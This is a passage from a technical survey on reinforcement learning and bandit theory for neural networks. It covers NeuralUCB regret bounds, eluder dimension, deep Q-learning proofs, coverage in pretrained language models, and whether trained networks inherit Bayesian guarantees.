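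These proofs cover the actual network and cannot fail because of an unlucky sample. However, the known input distribution makes the task far simpler than recognising photographs or predicting text. Gross and colleagues left larger transformers, with the additional kinds of layers that practical models use, to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two later applications of the method, by Wu and colleagues in 2024 and Jaburi and colleagues in 2025. As one remedy for the accumulating errors, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of typical behaviour, which would no longer be proofs.

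## What changes when the network chooses its own data by acting?

The theorems and certificates for networks mostly assume that a network's predictions do not affect how examples arrive. In reinforcement learning, the network's outputs determine the agent's actions and therefore the data it collects, so the agent must explore, as UCRL2 and posterior sampling do.

Suppose a news site shows each visitor one of two articles. It knows that half of all visitors click on the first article, but not that 60% would click on the second. It shows the second article to three visitors, and from then on always shows the article with the higher click rate so far. With probability 6.4%, none of the three visitors clicks, and the site never shows the second article again. It then loses an average of 0.1 clicks per visitor, although its predictions for the article it shows are accurate. Its expected regret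 therefore grows in proportion to the number of visitors. The site can avoid this only by sometimes showing the article that looks worse.

When actions also affect later situations, the agent has to estimate their long-term value. It usually bases these estimates partly on its earlier ones, so errors carry forward. Theorists have proved the most about neural networks in bandit problems, which leave out these delayed effects.

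### Exploring with a neural network

In each round of a contextual bandit problem, the agent sees $K$ options, each described by a list of numbers $x$, and picks one. The reward is $h(x)$ plus noise, where $h$ is an unknown function with values between 0 and 1. The comparator knows $h$ and picks the best option in every round.

Zhou, Li and Gu (2019), in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, introduced an algorithm called NeuralUCB, which applies the optimism of UCRL2 to a network. It trains a network $f$ of width $m$ on all past rewards and gives each option the score

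$$f(x;w) + \gamma_t\sqrt{\tfrac1m\, g^\top Z^{-1} g}, \qquad Z = I + \tfrac1m\sum_{\text{past choices}} g_i\,g_i^\top.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, and $\gamma_t$ sets the size of the exploration bonus. The agent picks the option with the highest score. The bonus is small if the option's gradient resembles those of past choices. For example, if $g$ has length $\sqrt m$ and all 99 past choices had exactly this gradient, the bonus is $\gamma_t/10$. If $g$ has the same length but is at right angles to all past gradients, the bonus is $\gamma_t$.

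The regret bound depends on the effective dimension, which measures how many different directions the options' gradients cover. Let $H$ be the table of neural tangent kernel values for all $TK$ options that appear over $T$ rounds, and let $\kappa_i$ be its eigenvalues. Then

$$\tilde d = \frac{\ln\det(I+H)}{\ln(1+TK)} = \frac{\sum_i \ln(1+\kappa_i)}{\ln(1+TK)}.$$

Suppose there are 10,000 options in total. If $H$ has ten eigenvalues of 1,000 and the rest are close to zero, $\tilde d$ is about 7.5. If all the options are unrelated under the kernel, so that every eigenvalue is 1, $\tilde d$ is about 753.

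If the network is wide enough and trains for long enough in each round, the regret is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$3\sqrt{T}\,\sqrt{B+2}\,\Big(\nu\sqrt{B+2+2\ln(1/\delta)}+3S\Big)+1, \qquad B=\tilde d\,\ln(1+TK),$$

where $\nu$ measures the noise and $S$, which is at least 1 here, measures how hard it is for the kernel to express $h$. Ignoring logarithms, this is of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$. The number of weights does not appear in it.

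With $T = 1{,}000$, $K = 10$, $\nu = 1/2$, $S = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 5,900 in the case with ten large eigenvalues and about 350,000 in the case with unrelated options. Regret can't exceed 1,000 in either case, so neither bound is informative. In the first case, if the ten eigenvalues keep growing in proportion to $T$, the bound becomes informative after about 75,000 rounds.

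The proof again needs an enormous width to keep the network in the lazy regime. One lemma requires the width $m$ to be at least of order $T^4K^4L^6/\lambda_0^4$, where $L$ is the depth and $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $H$. For 1,000 rounds with ten options, $T^4K^4$ alone is $10^{16}$. The lemma also doesn't allow exactly the same option to appear twice, because $\lambda_0$ would then be zero.

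### When the effective dimension grows

The bound is of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$, but $\tilde d$ can also grow with $T$. If every new option is unrelated to the earlier ones, $\tilde d$ grows almost in proportion to $T$. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) proved that an adversary who fixes the options and the reward function in advance can make the bound grow at least in proportion to $T$. The same holds for the bound in *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020), which has the same order but is for an algorithm that explores by drawing reward estimates at random. The bounds can therefore fail to guarantee sublinear regret, but this does not show that either algorithm has linear regret.

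*Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (Salgia, Vakili and Zhao, 2022) reports that, for ReLU networks whose inputs have $d$ coordinates and lie on a sphere, the best known upper limit on the effective dimension is of order $T^{(d-1)/d}$. For $d = 10$, this gives a regret bound of order $T^{0.9}\cdot T^{0.5} = T^{1.4}$, which is uninformative because it grows faster than $T$.

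Kassraie and Krause repaired this in 2022 with a variant of NeuralUCB whose regret is of order $\sqrt{\tilde d\,T}$. For $d = 10$ this gives $T^{0.95}$, which is sublinear, but halving the bound on average regret takes about a million times as many rounds. Salgia and colleagues obtained better rates for smoother networks. If the activation is $\max(0,u)^s$, the exponent is

$$\frac{2d+2s-3}{2d+4s-4}.$$

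With $d = 10$ and $s = 5$ the exponent is 0.75, so halving the average regret takes 16 times as many rounds. However, the theorem assumes that the reward function fits the network's kernel, and a smoother kernel fits fewer functions. Salgia and colleagues note that variants like Kassraie and Krause's tend to explore too much in experiments, and they propose an algorithm that did better in their own experiments.

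Deb and colleagues avoid the effective dimension by turning the bandit problem into online prediction. The agent predicts the loss of every option, then chooses at random, giving lower probability to options with higher predicted loss. In the usual form of this rule with $K$ options, an option whose predicted loss exceeds the lowest by $\Delta$ has probability $1/(K+\gamma\Delta)$. With two options, $\gamma = 100$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the agent picks the worse-looking option about 8% of the time. If the regret for predicting with squared loss is $R$, the bandit regret is of order $\sqrt{KTR}$. Chen and colleagues proved $\sqrt T$ prediction regret for wide networks, which gives a bandit regret of order $\sqrt K\,T^{3/4}$.

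Deb and colleagues add a small random perturbation to the network's predictions, which reduces $R$ to order $\ln T$ and the bandit regret to order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors. These bounds hold even if an adversary chooses the options. The proof still needs a width polynomial in $T$, and some network in the comparator class must fit all the outcomes almost perfectly. If the outcomes contain unpredictable noise, an online learner incurs a loss proportional to the noise variance in every round, while a comparator that fits the noise incurs almost none. The logarithmic regret therefore seems to require nearly noiseless outcomes.

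Later theorems still rely on very wide networks or an effective dimension. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (2020) gives an algorithm that explores with only the network's last layer. Its regret is of order $\sqrt T$ if the width is at least $T^3$, which is $10^{12}$ for 10,000 rounds. *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2025) uses several networks to explore, and its regret bound is larger than NeuralUCB's by a factor of $\sqrt{\tilde d}$. *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting* (2026) uses comparisons between pairs of options, but its regret bound still contains an effective dimension.

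### A reward hidden in a small cap

Better proofs can't remove every obstacle, because some rewards that a single ReLU unit can express are exponentially hard to find. Suppose each action $a$ is a point on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the reward is

$$h(a) = 5\max\big(0,\ \langle\theta,a\rangle-0.8\big)$$

for an unknown point $\theta$ on the sphere. The reward is 1 at $a=\theta$ and falls to zero at an angle of 37 degrees from it. The actions with a positive reward form a cap that covers at most a fraction $\tfrac12\cdot0.6^{\,d-1}$ of the sphere. That is one part in 200 for $d=10$, but one in 150 billion for $d=50$.

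Until the agent finds the cap, every reward is zero, and the agent learns from each trial only that $\theta$ is not within 37 degrees of the action it tried. If $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere on the sphere, the probability of finding the cap in $N$ trials is at most $N$ times the cap's share of the sphere, whatever the strategy. In 50 dimensions, the agent needs at least 74 billion trials for an even chance of finding the cap, and it loses one unit of reward on every trial before it does.

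As in the password game, predicting the rewards is easy, and the hard part is finding the first informative example. If the agent were given 50 actions from inside the cap with their rewards, it could usually find $\theta$ exactly by solving 50 linear equations.

The eluder dimension turns this kind of difficulty into a number. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, define it for a class of functions, a true function $f^\star$ and an accuracy $\varepsilon$, roughly as the length $n$ of the longest sequence of inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and functions $f_1,\dots,f_n$ in the class with

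$$|f_i(x_i)-f^\star(x_i)|>\varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{j<i}\big(f_i(x_j)-f^\star(x_j)\big)^2\le\varepsilon^2 \quad\text{for every } i.$$

In such a sequence, an agent that has seen all the earlier inputs can still be wrong about the next one. For the cap rewards, points on the sphere that are all more than 37 degrees apart form such a sequence. The reward function centred at any one of these points is zero at all the others, so testing the others reveals nothing about it. In 50 dimensions, the sphere has room for at least 148 billion such points.

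Regret bounds for optimistic algorithms typically grow with the square root of the eluder dimension. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) proves bounds of this kind for agents whose actions have delayed effects, and shows that for linear functions the dimension is roughly the number of parameters. The dimension also stays moderate if the linear function's output passes through an activation whose slope never falls below some positive value. Li and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary by constructing a class of single ReLU units that needs only about $d$ features, yet has an eluder dimension of at least $(R/4\varepsilon)^{d/2}$, where $R$ limits the size of the weights. For $R=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $d=20$, that is about $10^{14}$. The dimension is so large because a test on the flat part of the ReLU gives no information about the weights.

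A large eluder dimension doesn't always mean a problem is hard. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) discusses a class of single ReLU units whose eluder dimension is exponential, but for which another algorithm does better than the eluder bound suggests. The cap reward is hard, however, because the counting argument applies to every algorithm. *A Unified Model and Dimension for Interactive Estimation* (2023) also packs points on a sphere to derive exponential upper and lower bounds on a related dimension for such rewards.

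### Settling for a local optimum

Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, also prove that finding the best action can take exponentially many trials when the reward is a network with one hidden layer, even without noise. They add that optimism can fail when the true reward is linear, if the agent's hypotheses also include slightly nonlinear functions. An optimistic agent keeps testing caps as long as some hypothesis allows a high reward in an untested one.

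They respond by weakening the benchmark. Local regret compares the agent with the worst approximate local maximum. An action counts as an approximate local maximum if the reward's slope there is at most about $\varepsilon$ and its upward curvature is similarly small. Their algorithm, ViOlin, repeatedly takes the action that its learned model predicts will give the highest reward. It trains the model to predict the reward's slope and curvature as well as its size, so the agent can detect when a small change of action would help. The local regret is typically of order $T^{3/4}/\varepsilon^2$ and doesn't depend on the number of action dimensions. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, and ignoring constants, bringing the average local regret per round below 0.01 takes $10^{16}$ rounds.

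Low local regret guarantees good performance if every local maximum is also a global one. For some networks whose output weights are all negative, for example, the reward is concave in the action, and Dong and colleagues obtain ordinary regret of order $T^{7/8}$. In the cap problem, however, the reward is flat outside the cap, so every action there counts as a local maximum, and an agent that never earns anything has zero local regret.

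The theorem extends to deterministic environments with delayed effects. It assumes that the true reward or dynamics are in the agent's model class, and that the agent can find the action or policy with the highest predicted value under its model. Finding that action or policy is a hard optimisation problem for a network.

### Deep Q-learning

Many deep reinforcement learning systems estimate $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. A reward $t$ steps away counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as an immediate one, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, somewhat below 1. A deep Q-network, or DQN, stores its past experience in a replay buffer. For each stored step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, training moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

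$$y = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',a'),$$

where $Q_{\text{old}}$ is an earlier copy of the network. Errors in the copy become errors in the targets. If every round of training adds an error of 0.01 and $\gamma=0.99$, the errors can add up to $0.01/(1-0.99)=1$.

For models that are linear in features specified in advance, theorists can control both this accumulation and exploration. In *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026) study an algorithm whose regret over $N$ episodes of length $H$ with $d$ features is of order $d\sqrt{H^3N}$, close to the best possible. They prove that its regret grows only logarithmically with $N$ if the best action always beats the others by a fixed gap. But one term in their bound is of order $d^6H^5$, which is $10^{11}$ with ten features and ten steps.

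More general regret bounds apply to networks in principle. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, prove sublinear regret for agents that must do well even if the environment changes somewhat after training. Their bound depends on a version of the eluder dimension that considers only the errors in value estimates on states the agent's policies visit. They show that this dimension is small for tabular and linear problems, but someone would have to show the same for a network before the bound was informative about deep learning.

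Theorems about DQN itself usually avoid exploration by making an assumption about the data. Fan and colleagues treated each update in 2020 as an ordinary regression problem with independent examples. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, allow examples that depend on one another, provided that the dependence dies out exponentially. Suppose the targets are built from functions with smoothness $s$ and $d$ effective inputs. With $n$ examples per update, the resulting policy's shortfall in value then falls like

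$$n^{-s/(2s+2d)}\quad\text{instead of}\quad n^{-s/(2s+d)}.$$

With $s=1$ and $d=4$, halving the error takes 1,024 times as many dependent examples, compared with 64 times as many independent ones.

The full bound multiplies this rate by $\phi\sqrt{A}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $A$ is the number of actions and $\phi$ is the concentrability coefficient. It measures how much more often any policy that arises during learning might visit a state than that state appears in the training data. With $\gamma=0.99$, $A=4$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor is 20,000 even when $\phi=1$, but no policy can fall short by more than 100. So if the remaining constant is 1, the bound is vacuous until $n$ reaches about $10^{23}$.

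Assuming that $\phi$ is finite and moderate removes the problem of exploration. In the password game, data from random typing contain the right password about once in $2^{40}$ attempts, so $\phi$ is of that order and the bound is useless. The proof also assumes that each update finds the network with the lowest training loss, and that the behaviour generating the data stays fixed, whereas in practice it changes as the agent learns. It also assumes that the noise in the targets is independent of the state, which fails if some situations are less predictable than others.

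Halgryn and colleagues tested the assumption about dependence on three standard small environments. Successive states were clearly dependent, and sampling from the replay buffer reduced but did not remove this dependence. Within the sampled batches, the dependence faded roughly exponentially, as the theorem requires. However, they drew contiguous blocks of experience, and the theorem does not cover the usual DQN method of sampling with replacement. They also mention a regret bound for deep Q-learning with partly random actions, which Liu and colleagues proved in 2022 under smoothness assumptions.

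Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, analyses a related method in which the network estimates only the value of each state, and a separate predictive model helps choose the action. In this method, exploration biases the targets. If one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent chooses at random 10% of the time, it takes the worse action 5% of the time. The network learns that the state is worth 0.95 instead of 1, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

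Kolomeytsev splits the error of each update into six parts, which come from fitting the network, reusing old transitions, constructing the targets, replay, choosing actions and exploring. In tasks that last at most $H$ steps, only the errors of the latest $H-1$ rounds of updates affect the final policy. The expected loss goes to zero for a version of the algorithm that can restart the environment in states drawn from a fixed distribution, trains almost optimally and knows each action's exact score. For the practical version, with a replay buffer and stochastic gradient descent, Kolomeytsev proves only that the loss goes to zero if all six errors do, and nobody has proved that they do.

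The table shows what each proof assumes about exploration and optimisation, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Work | Guarantee | Exploration or coverage | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou, Li and Gu | Bandit regret $\tilde d\sqrt T$ | A bonus for unfamiliar options; no option repeats exactly | Gradient descent, analysed in the lazy regime |
| Deb and colleagues | Bandit regret $\sqrt{KT}$ | Random choice weighted by predicted loss | Online gradient descent in the lazy regime; some network fits every outcome |
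| Dong and colleagues | Local regret $T^{3/4}/\varepsilon^2$ | None beyond the model's predicted slopes and curvature | The agent can maximise its model's predicted reward |
| Halgryn and colleagues | Shortfall in value $n^{-s/(2s+2d)}$ | The data cover every policy that arises in learning | Each update minimises the training loss |
| Kolomeytsev | Expected loss goes to zero | Restarts from a distribution that covers the relevant states | Each update almost minimises the training loss |

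### Which environments deep reinforcement learning can solve

Deep reinforcement learning often succeeds in environments where these bounds are vacuous, and fails in others that look similar. In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), Cassidy Laidlaw, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan tested whether theory could be used to distinguish these environments. They collected 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks, including Atari games and simple grid worlds, and computed a complete table of states and transitions for each. They could then calculate earlier sample complexity bounds exactly and compare them with the performance of DQN and PPO, another widely used algorithm.

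The earlier bounds did not correlate well with whether deep reinforcement learning succeeded. A better predictor was a simpler property, whether the action with the highest value when the agent acts completely at random afterwards is also the optimal action. Deep reinforcement learning tended to succeed in environments with this property and to fail in the others.

The effective horizon generalises this property. Consider an agent that tries every sequence of $k$ actions from its current state, follows each with $m$ random playouts to the end of the episode, and takes the first action of the best sequence. With $A$ actions and episodes of length $T$, planning a whole episode takes at most about

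$$T\cdot A^k\cdot m\cdot T = T^2A^{H}, \qquad H = k+\log_A m,$$

steps. The effective horizon is the smallest $H$ for which this method finds an optimal policy with probability at least one half. Suppose there are four actions and 100 steps, and looking one step ahead with 16 playouts is enough. Then $H=3$ and the method takes 640,000 steps, while there are about $10^{60}$ possible action sequences. In the password game, random playouts almost never reach the reward, so the effective horizon is about 40.

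Bounds based on the effective horizon tracked the performance of PPO and DQN more closely than the earlier bounds did. They also predicted the effects of giving the agent extra intermediate rewards or a pretrained exploration policy. But the theorem concerns the method with random playouts, so its connection to deep networks is a correlation. A follow-up by Laidlaw, Russell, Dragan and Banghua Zhu extends the theory to environments with chance events. Its algorithm explores at random, then fits a value function to the results. The proof works for any regression method that predicts well on new data from the same source, but someone would still have to prove that a deep network does so.

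### Starting from a pretrained language model

Random exploration doesn't work for a language model, because almost all random strings of words are nonsense. But a pretrained model gives good answers some of the time, and reinforcement learning can make them more frequent. Theorists call this starting advantage coverage, which is roughly the probability that the pretrained model gives to near-optimal responses. If the probability of a correct answer is 1/1,000, a sample of 1,000 answers will contain one correct answer on average.

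In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), Dylan Foster, Zakaria Mhammedi and Dhruv Rohatgi analysed the role of coverage. They assume that the algorithm can use the pretrained model only by drawing samples from it, and that response probabilities depend on a linear function of known features. Under these assumptions, an algorithm can succeed with few reward evaluations even if coverage is poor, because it can choose responses that are informative about the features. But finding such responses takes computation, and poor coverage sets a lower limit on the running time of any algorithm of this kind. If a prompt's only good answer has probability $2^{-40}$, finding it would take about a trillion samples.

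Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, matches this lower limit while using close to the fewest possible reward evaluations. It draws many responses from the pretrained model and explores only among those. They also prove that methods that explore only by changing the training objective can't achieve the same guarantee in polynomial time.

Under further assumptions about what the model can represent, exploring one token at a time takes far fewer samples than drawing whole answers. If each of 40 tokens in the right answer has probability 1/2, the whole answer has probability $2^{-40}$, but the right token at each step is easy to draw. The extra assumptions must provide a way to judge partial answers, because otherwise the task reduces to the password game.

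In *The Coverage Principle*, published later in 2025, Fan Chen, Audrey Huang and colleagues examine where coverage comes from. Pretraining minimises the log loss on the next token, but a model with a lower log loss isn't always a better starting point for later training. They prove that next-token training nevertheless tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve with data faster than the log loss does, without the same dependence on text length. They also show that coverage is necessary and sufficient for methods such as best-of-$N$, which draws $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If each draw has a 1% chance of being a good answer, 300 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one.

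These results replace the concentrability assumption in the DQN proofs with a property of a particular model, which developers can partly measure. If 10,000 samples contain no correct answer, the model's probability of producing one is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But those samples can't distinguish a probability of one in 100,000, where more sampling would soon find a correct answer, from a probability of $2^{-40}$.

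## Can a trained network inherit the guarantee of the ideal agent it imitates?

A guarantee for Bayesian learners can carry over to a network that doesn't apply Bayes' rule. If the network's predictions stay close enough to those of an ideal mixture, its regret is the mixture's regret plus the extra loss caused by the difference. Kosoy goes further and argues that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have average Bayesian regret that vanishes in the long run, relative to some natural prior. She claims that deep reinforcement learning algorithms already meet this condition, though nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes.

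### What a proof would have to show

The claim would be almost trivial without the word "natural", because even an agent that always turns left has no regret under a prior that contains only environments where turning left is always best. A proof therefore has to describe the prior without reference to the algorithm, and the prior has to cover environments that people care about.

The expected regret against the best policy for an environment is never negative, so regret per round, averaged over the prior, can vanish only if it vanishes in every environment with positive weight. The news site that always shows the article with the higher click rate so far sometimes stops showing the better one for good, so the prior for that algorithm can't give any weight to that environment. An agent that acts at random 10% of the time keeps losing reward in almost every environment, so its exploration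 has to fade. The prior also can't include both two-door environments, and a network of fixed size can't represent the best policy for every environment on a long list.

Kosoy points to a result by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang as a lead. They proved that a three-layer network can learn anything that a similar network with smoother activations can express. This suggests which hypotheses the prior might cover, but the result concerns supervised learning from a fixed data set, so it doesn't address exploration.

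### Training a network on a chosen prior

Researchers can avoid the search for an unknown prior by choosing one and training the network on it. This is a form of meta-learning. For each training sequence, a program draws a source $\nu$ from the prior and generates $n$ symbols from it. The network predicts each symbol from the earlier ones and pays the log loss. As Li and Teng (2026) explain in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, the expected loss of a network $\rho$ splits into two parts:

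$$\mathcal{L}_n(\rho) = H(\xi_{1:n}) + D_n(\xi\,\|\,\rho).$$

The entropy $H$ is the loss that no predictor can avoid. The divergence $D_n$ adds up, over all $n$ steps, how far the network's predictions are from those of the Bayesian mixture $\xi$, and is zero only if the two agree. A network that minimises the total loss therefore predicts exactly as the mixture does, without having Bayes' rule programmed into it. Its weights stay fixed after training, and it learns about each new source "in context", through activations that change as it reads the sequence.

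This argument needs strong conditions, which *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) lists as a network with unlimited expressive power, training to the optimum and negligible generalisation error. When the sources are simple enough that the ideal predictions can be computed, experiments can test how close real networks come to them.

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks with two options each, all in episodes of 20 steps. In one task, the network predicts flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After $h$ heads in $t$ flips, the ideal probability of heads on the next flip is $(h+1)/(t+2)$. The networks had an input layer, an LSTM layer, which has memory, and an output layer. Each layer had 32 units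 for prediction and 256 for bandits. Training took 10 million steps for prediction and 100 million for bandits.

Mikulik and colleagues compared trained networks with ideal agents by adding up the divergence between their predictions over each episode in prediction tasks, and by comparing total rewards in bandit tasks. Over 500 episodes and ten training runs per task, they found the trained networks "virtually indistinguishable" from the ideal agents. Networks that saw only a short window of recent observations did much worse.

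They also compared the network's internal states with the ideal agent's. An ideal coin predictor needs only the numbers of heads and tails, so it treats heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads alike. A trained network may represent them differently. Probably for this reason, the ideal agent's states could reproduce the network's behaviour well, but the network's states did not always reproduce the ideal agent's behaviour.

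Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tested networks on harder sources. In one experiment, the probability of the next bit depended on a varying number of earlier bits, up to 24. The context tree weighting algorithm computes the exact Bayesian mixture for such sources. They trained five architectures in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences of 256 symbols. On 6,000 new sequences of the same length, the largest transformer matched the ideal regret and the largest LSTM came close. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, the transformers failed and the LSTMs did best.

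In another experiment, the sources were random computer programs, as in Solomonoff's predictor, but each ran for at most 1,000 steps. Nobody can compute the ideal loss here, so Grau-Moya and colleagues calculated an upper limit on it from the lengths of the programs. All the networks had losses below this limit, but the limit is loose. The networks also had higher regret on the output of longer programs, as the theory predicts. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the networks share the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

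A network may also learn a different prior from the one its designers intended. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares transformers with two ideal predictors, one that knows only the tasks seen in training and one that generalises to the whole family of tasks. On three toy problems, a Bayesian formula predicted where a transformer's behaviour would lie between the two, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. The difference matters for regret. Suppose a network has trained on only ten coins, with biases of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and has become the ideal predictor for those ten. On a fair coin it loses about 0.005 nats per flip for ever, because no coin on its list is fair. (A nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

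### How a small error adds up

For coins, the standard mixture predicts heads with probability $(h+\tfrac12)/(t+1)$ after seeing $h$ heads in $t$ flips. Its regret after $n$ flips is at most $\tfrac12\ln n+\ln 2$ on every sequence, or about 5 nats after 10,000 flips. A network whose loss is 0.001 nats per flip higher than the mixture's adds another 10 nats over those flips, and this excess grows in proportion to $n$ if the gap stays constant. The table shows how total regret depends on whether the gap shrinks.

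| Flips | Limit on the mixture's regret | Added by an error of 0.001 per flip | Added by an error of $0.1/\sqrt t$ at flip $t$ | Added by an error of $1/t$ at flip $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 10 | 20 | 9.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6 | 1,000 | 200 | 14 |

If the network's error stays constant, the average regret per flip never falls below 0.001, however good the mixture is. A guarantee of sublinear regret holds only if the error goes to zero as the sequence gets longer.

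A constant error per step is hard to avoid. Predicting a coin from $m$ earlier flips gives an expected log loss about $1/(2m)$ nats per flip higher than predicting it with a known bias. A transformer that can read only the latest 500 flips therefore has an excess loss of about 0.001 nats per flip, even after perfect training. Reducing this excess requires a longer window, so a sublinear regret guarantee would apply to a sequence of ever larger networks, as in the lazy regime.

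The training loss measures the divergence only up to length $n$, so it doesn't show how the network does on longer sequences. Short tests can't show whether the network's error shrinks along the sequence either. Over 20 flips, the ideal predictor in Mikulik and colleagues' coin task has a Bayesian regret of about 1.1 nats, and an error of 0.001 nats per flip would add only 0.02 nats. Researchers have to measure the error separately at each position in a long sequence. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) defines such a measure for transformers, the gap to Bayes. The gap is never negative when averaged over the prior, but it can be negative on a particular source, because the network may happen to predict that source better than the ideal mixture does.

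### Good on average, bad in rare environments

Even a tiny total error can ruin the guarantee for an individual source. Let $\eta$ be the total divergence $D(\xi\|\rho)$ in bits over the whole sequence, and let $w$ be the prior weight of the true source. The ideal mixture's expected regret is at most $\log_2(1/w)$. Li and Teng prove that the network's is at most

$$1.58\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

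With $\eta=0.01$, the limit for a source with weight 1/1,000 is 10 bits for the ideal mixture and 32 bits for the network. For a source with weight 1/1,000,000, the limits are 20 bits and about 15,900 bits.

An example shows why the second term is unavoidable. Suppose a certain opening occurs in one of every million training sequences, but in every sequence from the rare source. Suppose also that the network gives even odds on each of the 10,000 predictions after this opening. Each of these predictions adds at most one bit of divergence, so together they add at most 0.01 bits to the training average. But on the rare source, the network gives even odds 10,000 times when the ideal mixture may already be almost certain of each outcome. Li and Teng prove that, for Solomonoff's prior, infinitely many computable sources allow damage of this order.

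The extra loss is much smaller on average over sources. If nature draws the source from the training prior, replacing the mixture with the network adds exactly $\eta$ to the expected log loss, or 0.01 bits in the example. Approximation therefore weakens a bound on Bayesian regret far less than a bound for every environment, which favours the kind of guarantee Kosoy has in mind. The dependence on the training prior is also a reason to include important tasks in the training data. If a family of sources makes up a share $\lambda$ of training, the network's average extra loss on that family, compared with an ideal predictor made for it, is at most $1.58\,(\log_2(1/\lambda)+\eta/\lambda)$. Raising the share from 1% to 10% lowers this limit from 12 bits to 5.4.

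*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) recounts a related result that Wakayama and Suzuki proved for squared loss. The risk of an in-context learner is exactly the sum of its distance from the ideal predictor and the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor. If the inputs at test time differ from those in training, only the distance increases.

None of these results determines $\eta$. Li and Teng bound the average extra error by the sum of three terms: the best error that the architecture allows, the error from imperfect optimisation, and a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of training sequences. Their theorem takes the optimisation error as given. Bounding it for a deep transformer would require an analysis of training that theorists have so far completed only for much simpler networks. Li and Teng also leave open what happens on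 test sequences longer than those in training.

For Solomonoff's full predictor, no network can keep $\eta$ finite on endless sequences. Given any program that predicts bits, including a trained network, consider the sequence in which the next bit is always the one to which the program gives the lower probability. The program loses at least one bit per symbol forever. But a slightly longer program can generate this sequence, so Solomonoff's predictor has bounded regret on it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) traces the conflict to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Tom Sterkenburg concluded in 2018 that no computable approximation keeps any of the predictor's optimality properties. But the sequence constructed against a network is about as complex as the network, so this argument doesn't show that networks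 must fail on ordinary data.

### Imitating an agent that acts

A network's prediction errors simply add up when its predictions don't affect the sequence it receives, but an agent's errors also change its later observations. Suppose a network imitates an expert algorithm and, given the same history, picks a different action with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step. After the first difference, the two may never agree again. With rewards between 0 and 1, the network can earn up to about $\varepsilon T^2/2$ less than the expert over $T$ steps. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=1{,}000$, that is 500, compared with about 32 for the regret of an expert whose regret is $\sqrt T$. Keeping the extra loss below 32 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.00006. This bound is pessimistic because a good bandit algorithm usually recovers from one odd choice.

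Licong Lin, Yu Bai and Song Mei analysed this kind of imitation in 2023, for a transformer that reads the history of a task and learns to predict the expert's next action. They proved that transformers of moderate size can closely approximate optimistic and posterior-sampling algorithms for linear bandits, and an optimistic algorithm for MDPs with finitely many states. How well the trained transformer imitates the expert depends on the capacity of the model class and on how much the histories in the training data differ from those the expert would produce, so coverage is needed here too. This result assumes that training finds the best fit to the data.

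Language models receive no such training, but they may have picked up good decision rules from text. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024), Chanwoo Park and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4 on repeated decisions with changing losses and on repeated games. The models' regret often appeared to grow sublinearly, though no finite experiment can establish that. The paper's theoretical explanation assumes that the training text records people who choose in a particular, partly random way. Park and colleagues also found simple cases in which GPT-4 failed to keep its regret low.

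To correct these failures, they proposed training a model directly on its own regret over many sampled sequences of losses, which requires no examples of optimal actions. For a transformer with a single attention layer, they proved that minimising this "regret-loss" can produce a known algorithm with sublinear regret. A deeper model might still not reach the minimum, and low regret on the sampled sequences would still have to carry over to others.

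A follow-up from 2025 applies the idea to existing language models. The model attempts a series of decisions many times, then trains on the attempts with the lowest regret, including the reasoning it wrote. Repeating this cycle improved the decisions of several models, including GPT-4o mini. As before, the proof of low regret covers only a single-layer transformer in a simplified setting.

### Is training itself a kind of Bayesian inference?

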